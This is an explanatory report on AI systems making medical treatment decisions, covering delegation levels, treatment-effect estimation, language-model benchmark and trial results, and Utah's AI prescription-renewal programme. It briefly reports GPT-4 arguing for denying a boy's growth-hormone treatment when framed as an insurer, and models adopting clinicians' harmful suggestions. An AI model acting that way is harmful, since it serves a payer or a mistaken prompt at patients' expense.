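# Should AI systems make high-stakes medical treatment decisions, and what criteria would they need?

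## What it means for an AI system to decide a treatment

Some AI systems used in medical treatment estimate how likely a patient is to recover or die, others propose a drug or an operation, and a few start, change or refuse a treatment without a clinician approving the individual case. The term "AI system" covers any software that has learned from data how to produce its output, from a short statistical score to a chatbot. Most approved products so far read medical images. Nearly three-quarters of the more than 1,000 AI applications that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for clinical use were in radiology, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025).

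A treatment decision is the choice to give, withhold, delay or refuse to pay for a treatment, which goes further than reading an image. It is high-stakes when a wrong choice can do grave, irreversible harm. Utah's AI regulator also considers severity and reversibility. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office becomes less willing to test a clinical use of AI as the possible harm gets worse and harder to reverse.

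### Three kinds of decision

The most familiar kind of treatment decision concerns one patient. The Hastings Center's *A Patient's Journey with Medical AI*, a teaching tool from an American bioethics institute, follows a fictional patient, Mrs. Jones, who has a biopsy of a dark spot on her neck. An AI system finds a moderate risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and suggests either watching the spot or removing it at once. Her doctor leans towards watching. The choice should depend only on Mrs. Jones herself: her chance of cancer, the burden of surgery, and how much uncertainty she can live with. She can also refuse treatment.

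Ranking patients for a scarce treatment is different, because giving it to one patient means denying it to another. If two people need the last intensive-care bed, knowing that both would benefit does not settle who gets it. Someone has to decide whether priority goes to the sicker patient, the one more likely to survive, or the one who has waited longer. A priority score assigns each patient a number based on such a rule.

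Isaac Kohane, a professor at Harvard Medical School, tested three large language models, AI systems that learn from text and answer questions in ordinary language, on comparisons of this sort. He drew 200 pairs from 1,000 simulated patients, judged which patient in each pair to prioritise, defer or send to the emergency room, and put the same pairs to GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. Harvard Magazine reports that the models did well on straightforward cases but agreed with him much less on ambiguous ones, especially where both patients had acute needs. Those are the pairs in which the medical facts do least to settle the choice. One person's judgment is a weak standard, however, and newer models have replaced the ones he used.

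Insurers decide whether to pay for a treatment, and many require prior authorisation, their approval before they will cover it. In the Hastings Center's story, an algorithm marks Mrs. Jones's follow-up imaging as low priority, the insurer refuses to cover it, and the agent who finally answers her call cannot explain why. She could still have the imaging if she paid for it herself, but a patient who cannot afford it goes without, so a refusal to pay often has the same effect as a refusal to treat. The insurer also saves money when it refuses. Kohane estimates that a three per cent drop in authorisation rates across the system could redirect billions of dollars.

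Evidence for delegating one of these decisions to an AI system does not justify delegating the others. A model that predicts survival accurately may help Mrs. Jones's doctor treat her without determining who should get the last bed or how much an insurer should spend.

### Models, targets and proxies

An AI system relies on a model, which is a formula or program that turns inputs into an output. Inputs are facts about the patient, such as age, blood pressure or the text of a clinic letter. The target is what developers want the model to predict, such as death within 90 days. They fit the model to records of past patients, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs come close to what happened.

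Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes its place. A hospital that wants to know which patients are getting worse might use transfer to intensive care as the proxy. But transfers also depend on whether a bed was free, so a model trained on transfers will pick up patterns in bed supply as well as illness.

The user's request largely determines what a large language model does, because its developers do not fit it to a single medical target. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic describe "agents" that add tools to such a model. An agent asked to optimise a patient's blood-thinning treatment can retrieve the guidelines, assess the risk of bleeding, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring programme.

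The fitted survival formula is at the simple end of these systems. Statisticians choose a limited set of inputs, and a computer calculates the weight of each from past patients' data. Some people dispute that this is AI, and existing definitions do not settle the question. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, use the term to mean machine learning, in which algorithms extract patterns from large amounts of data and give probabilities for new cases. A survival formula does much the same on a smaller scale. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) defines AI more broadly, as any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which would include even rules that a programmer wrote by hand. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to describing medical software in billing codes, leaves AI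 undefined and classifies software by what its output does in a patient's care.

The Association's approach is the sensible one for judging delegation. A patient who misses out on an organ does so because of a ranking, however simple its arithmetic, and a formula has a target and blind spots just as a larger model does. Complexity does matter for testing and explanation. A fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and anyone who has the weights can check it, whereas GPT-4 sometimes contradicted itself in Kohane's experiment.

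### From a prediction to a decision

A model may estimate that a patient in intensive care with sepsis, a severe infection in which organs begin to fail, has a 30 per cent risk of deteriorating. Her doctor cannot decide how to treat her from that number alone.

Suppose that a certain drug helps patients who would otherwise deteriorate and harms those who would not. Write p for the risk, B for the benefit to a patient of the first sort and H for the harm to a patient of the second. On average the drug does more good than harm when

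pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H / (B + H).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the benefit counts nine times as much as the harm, the threshold is 10 per cent and the patient gets the drug. If the two count equally, it is 50 per cent and she does not. The prediction is the same in both cases, and it may be perfectly accurate. What changed is the goal, meaning the view of how bad each outcome is, and no quantity of patient records can supply that. (The sum also assumes that someone knows what the drug does. A risk model does not show this, since a patient at very high risk may be one whom no drug can help.)

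An insurer might include the price in the same calculation. With a cost C in the same units, the condition becomes p > (H + C) / (B + H). If B is 9, H is 1 and C is 3, all invented figures, the threshold rises from 10 to 40 per cent. Under these rules, the doctor would treat this patient and the insurer would turn her down, even though both use the same prediction.

A single phrase in the request can set a large language model's goal. Kohane gave GPT-4 the case of a short boy with low growth hormone and no clear cause. The model recommended growth hormone when he asked it to answer as a paediatric endocrinologist, a specialist in children's hormones, but gave a scientific rationale for denying the treatment when he asked it to answer as an insurer's representative. This is one case from a talk, and GPT-4 is an old model. But a more capable model would not remove the effect, because the two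 answers serve different goals and each may serve its goal competently.

Some systems have no visible threshold. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, by maximising a reward that its developers define. Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, discuss the "AI Clinician", a program of this kind that members of the group had built to guide sepsis treatment. Large volumes of intravenous fluid may improve the heart's output for a while but raise the risk of kidney failure later, so the developers must choose whether the reward counts immediate, intermediate or final results. They make that choice before any patient arrives, and a doctor cannot see it in the suggested dose.

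### Degrees of delegation

How much of a treatment decision a hospital delegates to an AI system is a separate question from how the model works. The same sepsis patient can illustrate five degrees of delegation. She is receiving a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels to raise blood pressure, and the decision is whether to increase the dose.

At the lowest degree, the system only informs. It might show a 30 per cent risk and leave the doctor to work out the dose. At the next degree, it recommends a treatment, such as a higher dose, but nothing happens until the doctor orders it. Both are decision support, software that advises a clinician who then decides. Festor and colleagues add that the team should still be able to function if the software fails, which is a useful test for systems of this kind.

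Suppose an AI system makes a higher dose the default. It alerts the doctor, and the pump switches to that dose in ten minutes unless she cancels. She formally keeps control, but if she is busy at another bed, the dose changes without any clinician having judged it. The change is then an autonomous decision, meaning one that takes effect without a clinician approving that case.

When the system decides subject to review, the pump setting changes immediately, and the doctor can override the system by setting its output aside for this patient. The doctor may watch continuously or come only when the system sends an alert, which requires the system to detect when its own output is unreliable. At the top of the scale, the system decides alone, with no human standing by. Festor and colleagues called this unrealistic for drug dosing in 2021 and doubted that it would ever be desirable. Their judgment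 that it was unrealistic may be out of date because it concerns technology, but their doubt about its desirability does not.

Two published scales match these degrees roughly:

| Degree | What changes the dose | American Medical Association | Festor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | The doctor's own order | Assistive or augmentative | Level 1 |
| Recommends | The doctor's order, on the system's proposal | Autonomous, Level I | Level 1 |
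| Sets the default | The system, unless the doctor cancels in time | Autonomous, Level II | No level |
| Decides subject to review | The system, and the doctor can reverse it | Autonomous, Level III | Levels 2 and 3 |
| Decides alone | The system | No level | Level 4 |

These labels can mislead. The American Medical Association applies the word "autonomous" even to software whose recommendation a physician must accept or reject, although such software is decision support. Festor and colleagues assign the burden of responsibility at levels 3 and 4 to the AI, but software cannot literally bear it at present because it holds no medical licence and pays no damages.

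One product can also have different degrees of autonomy in different cases. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) proposes that the algorithm act by itself on cases that meet set criteria and only support the clinician in the rest. The legal paper *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, on European data-protection law, describes a similar middle category, the partially automated decision, in which the system decides but requests human input in certain instances. The degree of autonomy can also depend on which decision the AI reaches. The Hastings Center describes a California law under which insurers may let AI alone approve a claim but not deny one.

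A system's formal degree of autonomy can also understate its influence. Mrs. Jones's doctor makes the final choice, so her case counts as a recommendation, yet the doctor relies heavily on the system and never tells her so. People sometimes accept a machine's output when they should reject it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Where this bias is strong, a recommendation may determine the treatment as firmly as an order would. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in clinical care, warns against using a single autonomy label for a related reason. It calls for a separate account of what the machine can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who sets the goals, approves risky actions, overrides the system and remains accountable.

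### Practice in late 2026

In late 2026 most AI systems used in treatment still gave information or recommendations rather than making decisions. Dinc and Ardic, writing in July, describe agents that gather information and do preparatory work while clinicians make the final decisions. The exceptions were mostly narrow. Some hospital ventilators adjusted themselves to wean patients off breathing support. Utah was letting AI systems renew certain prescriptions and, from 5 October, write first prescriptions for acne, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). In Britain a survival score fitted to data ranked candidates for donor livers. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, was running a pilot in six states in which private companies could use AI to handle prior authorisation, although a clinician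 had to review every denial (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, 2026).

Anyone who proposes to hand over more than this has a number of questions to answer:

- Which decision would the system take, for which patients and at which degree of delegation, and what would force it to pass a case to a person?
- What is the model's target, and how far does it lie from what matters to the patient?
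- Who chose the goal and the threshold, and did the people affected have a say?
- Do patients fare better with the system than with the care they get now, and which groups fare worse?
- How bad is the worst plausible error, and can anyone undo it?
- Can patients and clinicians learn the reasons for an output well enough to contest it?
- Who can override the system, how much time do they have, and do they in fact catch its mistakes?
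- What must the clinic or insurer tell the patient, and what may the patient refuse?
- Who answers for the harm when the decision is wrong?

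## How AI systems choose treatments, and how well

An AI system can choose a treatment in two main ways. A model can estimate from past patients' records how this patient would fare under each option, or a large language model can read a description of the case and write a plan. Estimates from records go wrong mainly because doctors did not choose past treatments at random. Language models avoid some of this problem, but they leave out necessary steps, and their plans change with details that should make no difference.

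### Estimating the effect of a treatment

A doctor choosing a treatment needs what a risk score leaves out: how much the drug would change the patient's chances. Write Y(1) for the patient's outcome with the drug and Y(0) for her outcome without it, counting survival as 1 and death as 0. Her individual treatment effect is

τ = Y(1) − Y(0).

Nobody can observe this quantity, because she either receives the drug or does not. Statisticians therefore estimate the average effect among patients who share her recorded characteristics, x:

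τ(x) = E[Y(1) | X = x] − E[Y(0) | X = x],

where E stands for an average. A simple way to do it is to fit one model to patients who received the drug and another to patients who did not, enter her characteristics into both, and subtract. If the models give 70 and 62 per cent survival, the estimated effect is eight percentage points.

The subtraction is valid only if x includes everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome, and if some patients like her received the drug and others did not. The first condition often fails because doctors give drugs to the patients who seem to need them. Epidemiologists call the resulting error confounding by indication.

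Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 50 to 40 per cent in severe cases and from 10 to 5 per cent in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80 of 100 severe cases and 20 of 100 mild ones. Then 33 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 18 of the 100 untreated, so the drug appears to increase deaths even though it reduces them. Comparing treated and untreated patients of the same severity shows the true effect, if the records include severity. But doctors often act on signs that aren't recorded, such as a patient's colour or how hard she is working to breathe.

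A pneumonia model from the 1990s had a related fault. Researchers wanted to know which patients could safely stay at home, so they trained models to predict death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, recounts that one model learned that asthma lowered the risk of dying. The data supported this rule because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made these patients low-risk. More records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the rule, because it was accurate as long as doctors kept treating asthma as dangerous.

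Data from a randomised trial remove the problem, because chance decides who gets the drug. Researchers can also use the trial to check the individual estimates, by sorting participants by the benefit the model predicted and seeing whether treated patients did better than untreated ones in the group with the highest predictions. But for most treatment choices in a hospital, no large enough trial exists, so developers go back to the records.

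### Treatment policies learned in intensive care

Intensive care is harder still, since a patient with sepsis needs a new decision every few hours and each dose affects the next decision. The AI Clinician, the sepsis program mentioned earlier, learned a treatment policy from American intensive-care records. Every four hours it chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor doses. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues reported in 2018 that death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the program would have chosen.

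That finding is weaker than it sounds, because patients whose treatment matched the policy may have had straightforward illnesses, and doctors may have departed from it for patients who were already deteriorating. This is confounding by indication again, but here the patient's condition affects whether the doctor's treatment matches the program's, rather than whether the patient gets a particular drug.

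Researchers try to correct for the mismatch by reweighting past patients. Each patient gets a weight that reflects how likely the new policy was to give the doses she actually received, compared with how likely her doctors were to give them:

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ).

Here sₜ is the patient's condition at decision t, aₜ is the dose she received, π is the new policy and μ is the doctors' habits. If the policy always picks a single dose, her weight drops to zero the first time a doctor gave a different one. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, only about one patient in 1,000 will match it across ten decisions, so an estimate from a database of 10,000 patients would depend on roughly ten of them. Old records provide less evidence about a policy the more it differs from existing practice, which is a problem because a policy has to differ from existing practice to improve on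 it.

Later tools that recommend a treatment, rather than estimate a risk, have addressed narrower choices. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) learned a rule from patient records for when to add vasopressin, a second drug that raises blood pressure. The rule would have started the drug in more patients, and sooner, than doctors did, and patients whose care followed it had lower odds of dying. Because the rule covers only one decision, far more patients' records match it and can be used to estimate its effect. But the records still omit some of the reasons for doctors' choices, so a rule of this kind needs a randomised trial to show whether it saves lives.

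### Asking a large language model

A language model writes a treatment plan word by word, using patterns learned from text such as textbooks, guidelines and trial reports. Much of the information about drugs in these sources comes from randomised trials, which avoids some of the confounding in hospital records. However, the model does not normally produce an estimate of the treatment's effect on the individual patient that anyone could check against outcomes, and the quality of its plan is limited by the description of the case.

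Developers have extended the basic method in two ways. "Reasoning" models, such as OpenAI's o1, generate intermediate steps before they answer. Retrieval systems search guidelines and journal articles and base their answers on the passages they find.

Newer models do very well on written cases. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave o1-preview, an early version of o1, five case descriptions based on real patients and asked about the next steps in management, which includes tests and follow-up as well as treatment. Two physicians marked the answers against a scoring guide based on a consensus of 25 experts. The model's median score was 89 per cent. In an earlier study of the same five cases, median scores were 34 per cent for physicians with ordinary reference tools, 41 per cent for physicians with GPT-4, and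 42 per cent for GPT-4 alone.

In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the blogger allenlimd objects that the 55-point gap between the model and the unaided physicians "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority". Judging by the title, the likely reason is that a scoring guide that gives points for each item rewards long lists, and a model will list everything, while doctors tend to leave out what a colleague would take for granted. The comparison also used only five cases. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview is harder to dismiss because both models were scored on the same cases with the same guide, though some of it may also come from longer answers.

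### Measuring harm on written cases

An AI system can score well on average and still give a few dangerous answers. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests for such answers, and a 2026 revision extends the test to much newer models. The researchers adapted 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent electronically to specialists, changing them so that no patient was identifiable. For these cases they compiled 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians judged it severe.

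One case involves a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. She wants to continue, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a cautious second attempt reasonable, given her wishes and the lack of alternatives, and proposed a slower infusion with other drugs beforehand. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

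The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 per cent across 20 language models and four retrieval tools made for clinicians. The retrieval tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have carried that potential in 37 per cent of cases, so even the worst model was safer than no advice. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test, which are harder for a doctor checking the output to notice than a dangerous drug it recommends.

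Wu and colleagues also rewrote each case in ten ways that specialists agreed should not change the advice, for instance by adding an irrelevant past illness. Every model did worse on the rewritten versions.

For comparison, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. Those assigned to work with GPT-5.4 scored higher than those using conventional resources, but lower than the leading models working alone.

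These percentages are not rates of injury. The scoring is strict. A step that a plan implies but doesn't state often counts as omitted, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may not see as part of the question. The cases came from outpatient clinics and mostly involved puzzling problems of low urgency. The plans were also scored by a language model. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites work by Nasser in which different language models showed almost no agreement on the absolute scores they gave to answers (0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model used for scoring in NOHARM has a narrower task, which is to match the steps in a plan to a list that physicians have already rated. On a sample of 1,410 such judgments, it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The ranking of models is therefore more trustworthy than any single harm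 rate.

A model tested alone also has the advantage that nobody has misled it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), researchers gave 21 models cases that included a clinician's mistaken reasoning. Diagnostic accuracy fell, and models repeated harmful next steps the clinician had proposed, some much more than others. Asking the same model several times and keeping only the steps that appeared in most answers removed many of the harmful ones. For ten of the models, it would have removed all the steps that could lead to death. In a real clinic, the doctor's first impression is usually in the notes, so a model that does well on cases without one may not do as well there.

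### Chatbots and the decision to seek emergency care

Patients who consult a chatbot on their own must instead decide whether to go to hospital now, see a doctor this week or stay at home. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The next month, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, published a safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls it the first independent one.

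Researchers tested ChatGPT Health on 60 scenarios across 21 specialties, with three physicians setting the correct level of urgency for each. According to TechBriefly (2026), they ran every scenario under 16 conditions, changing details such as the patient's race, sex or insurance, for a total of 960 conversations. ChatGPT Health rated 52 per cent of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. It did well on textbook cases such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that it recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours for patients with impending respiratory failure or diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

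The 52 per cent figure covers only the emergencies among the 60 scenarios, so a few difficult ones could have changed it considerably. The physicians set the standard but did not take the test themselves, so the result gives an error rate without showing whether a telephone nurse or a family doctor would have done better. OpenAI has said that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). But telling someone with failing lungs to wait a day is in effect a treatment decision, and a better average score would not excuse such an error.

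### Diagnosis from real emergency records

The *Science* paper also went beyond written exercises, though only for diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1 and two senior physicians the same text from the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. They asked for a list of possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians judged the lists without being told the source, and could rarely guess whether a list came from o1 or a physician.

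| Share of cases with the exact or a very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the physicians was widest when patients arrived and their records held the least information. This is good evidence that o1 could offer a useful second opinion from notes. But the physicians also worked only from text, without seeing or hearing the patient, so the test left out a good part of what they do. The comparison involved just two doctors at one hospital.

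A better diagnosis also does not necessarily lead to better treatment. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions often depend on how urgent the case is, where the patient should go and what to do at once, and their experiment measured none of these. A doctor may correctly give fluids and antibiotics to a patient in shock before she has a diagnosis, or she may have the right diagnosis and choose the wrong dose. On another set of cases in the same paper, o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss.

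### From actors to live patients

Google has run increasingly realistic tests of its medical chatbot, AMIE, which uses its Gemini models. During a conversation, AMIE keeps a running summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses, a note of the information still missing and a draft plan, and it uses these to choose the next question.

AMIE's strongest results on treatment come from simulations. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 multi-visit scenarios. Specialists who did not know which was which judged AMIE's management reasoning to be no worse than the physicians', and more precise. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes a video version tested alongside 30 physicians in 300 consultations with actors, and claims expert-level performance.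 Actors portray a known illness and tell a consistent story, which makes scoring possible but also makes the task easier.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested AMIE with real patients. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations and the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one. Among the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 90 per cent, and its first choice was right for 56 per cent.

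AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, which the researchers kept from both patients and doctors. Evaluators who didn't know the source of each plan compared AMIE's plans with those of the clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners. They found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

AMIE's plans compared well with the clinicians' even though AMIE had only the chat to work from. The clinicians could examine the patient and order tests, and they had received AMIE's summary of the chat, although some had no time to read it. However, with 98 patients, finding no significant difference does not rule out a real one, and since nobody carried out the plans, the study cannot show what would have happened to the patients. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health problems.

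The largest body of evidence on AI in treatment decisions for real patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult runs in the background of the electronic record and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review clinicians' entries. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice, and red for a warning that the clinician must open before continuing. Clinicians still choose the treatment, so Penda's results apply only to decision support.

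*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of those clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda and OpenAI staff ran the study. AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write better notes, which makes it harder to judge the care from the notes.

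*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), reports a trial in the same chain that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, again with GPT-4o, and analysed 9,347 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group.

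After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the range of plausible values ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the trial randomised clinicians, not patients, and the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. With or without the adjustment, the trial did not show that patients recovered better with the tool.

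The same trial did find that reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to call the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool, with odds 71 per cent higher. But clinicians with and without the tool did not differ in correct use of antibiotics, treatment of high blood pressure or referral of malnourished children. A panel also reviewed 1,000 of the system's red warnings and judged 4.2 per cent of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

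Several things could explain why treatment plans were better but outcomes were similar. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get well whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for improvement. Penda already audited its care closely, and its clinicians were free to ignore the advice. Or the reviewers may have given credit for things that matter little to recovery. The trial's results do not show which explanation is right, but they do show that reviewers' approval of a plan cannot replace measuring whether patients recover.

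### What a trial of superiority must measure

None of these studies shows that patients end up healthier when an AI system chooses their treatment than when clinicians do. The studies of written cases compared plans that nobody carried out. The Penda trial followed patients, but it compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. Showing that the system itself is better would require a trial in which one group of patients receives the treatment the system chose and a similar group receives what clinicians chose without it. The trial would also need a safeguard against plainly dangerous proposals, and each use of it would have to count as a failure of the system. Otherwise, patients rescued by clinicians would be counted as the system's successes.

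A trial's main outcome should be something patients would recognise as a benefit, such as survival, recovery or avoiding a hospital stay. Detecting differences in such outcomes takes many patients. A trial needs about 10,800 patients in each group to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent by the usual statistical standards, and more if it randomises clinicians. The Penda trial had fewer than 4,700 in each group. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients. A trial in intensive care could be far smaller, because deaths there are common.

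When outcomes are too rare to measure, researchers can still judge decisions against stronger evidence than the clinical notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues did this at two clinics in Nigeria for *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026). Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians on site then saw and treated the same patients and assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests showed which patients had the common conditions.

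A trial should measure harm separately and set a limit in advance on how much worse than clinicians the system may be. A small study without incidents proves little, because if no serious event occurs among n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. None of the 100 AMIE conversations needed a safety stop, but the true rate could still be about three in every hundred. The Penda trial recorded 14 deaths or hospital admissions with the tool and 17 without, and Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading this as proof of equal safety. A trial should also record omissions, unnecessary tests and cost, where AMIE's plans were weaker, and report results for groups of patients who might fare worse than average.

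Finally, a trial result applies to the specific model that the researchers tested. By the time the Penda trial appeared, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models. Google's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a randomised trial with the American provider Included Health, and that trial faces the same problem. A newer model may well do better, but a clinic that switches to it has changed the treatment policy that the trial examined. It needs a new comparison, perhaps a smaller one, on the outcomes and harms that mattered in the original trial.

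## AI systems that treat without a doctor's approval

### Devices that have long acted alone

Some machines were treating patients without a doctor's approval long before anyone suggested that language models do so. Surgeons implanted the first automatic defibrillator in a patient in 1980. A modern one sits under the skin of the chest, usually with a wire into the heart that senses each beat. If the heart beats faster than a set rate for long enough, the device can try to break the rhythm with a burst of small electrical pulses and, if that fails, give a shock. A patient whose heart has stopped pumping faints within seconds and can die within minutes, so no doctor could approve the shock in time.

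A harmless fast rhythm can cross the threshold and trigger a painful shock while the patient is awake. In the MADIT-RIT trial, Moss and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 1,500 patients to different device settings. Devices that ignored rates below 200 beats a minute gave far fewer patients unnecessary treatment than devices set to 170, and fewer of their patients died. Researchers could run this test because a few numbers define the device's treatment policy.

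Automated insulin delivery systems make frequent treatment decisions for people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software raises or lowers the flow from an insulin pump. Too much insulin can kill, so the software limits the dose and cuts the flow when glucose is falling. Most users still have to enter their meals. In a six-month trial of 168 people (Brown and colleagues, 2019), those with an automated system increased their time in the target glucose range from 61 to 71 per cent, while those with a sensor and pump but no automation stayed at 59 per cent.

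Engineers wrote most of these rules by hand, so many of the devices are not AI in the sense of software that learned from data. They still make decisions autonomously, and doctors accept this because each device relies mainly on one measured variable, follows a fixed rule, and works within a range of values in which researchers have tested it. A doctor also chose the patient and the settings beforehand. The insulin system can also measure the effect of its last dose and correct for it.

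A prescription renewal has few of these features. Whether a blood pressure drug still suits a patient depends on her kidneys, her other drugs and how she feels, and software gets much of this information only from her answers. If it wrongly renews the drug, the harm may take months to appear.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah is testing whether an AI system can decide on prescription renewals. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a New York company whose system uses large language models. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce rules that would otherwise forbid it. The federal Food and Drug Administration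 has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew, for 30, 60 or 90 days, a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written, but not to start a drug or change a dose. The original list had 192 drugs, from vitamin E to antidepressants, contraceptives and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. The list excludes injections and controlled substances, which are drugs that the law restricts because people may misuse them.

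To renew a prescription, the patient first verifies her identity through an outside company and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the names and reads the drug and dose from the photo. It then searches Surescripts, a national network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If the network shows a more recent prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.

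The system then confirms how the patient takes the drug, what it is for and whether it is working. It asks about side effects, allergies, symptoms, new illnesses and any blood tests that were due, and checks the patient's other medicines and supplements for interactions. It then applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician. It should escalate if it finds conflicting information, a complicated history or a possible complication of the drug. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

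Doctronic and the state planned to reduce physician review in three phases. In the first, a physician would approve each renewal before it reached the pharmacy, for the first 250 patients. In the second, the system would send renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians would review every one afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients. In the third, physicians would review a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent of renewals. The agreement requires Doctronic to report measures such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no required level for any of them.

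The state has since made the second phase harder to reach. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, each group of medications now moves to that phase separately, after 250 prescriptions within the group and only with the office's approval.

### What the first five months showed

Physicians approved or rejected every renewal during this period, so the system was still giving decision support. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* said Utah was letting AI renew prescriptions "without human oversight", but this was only partly true even of the plan for later phases.

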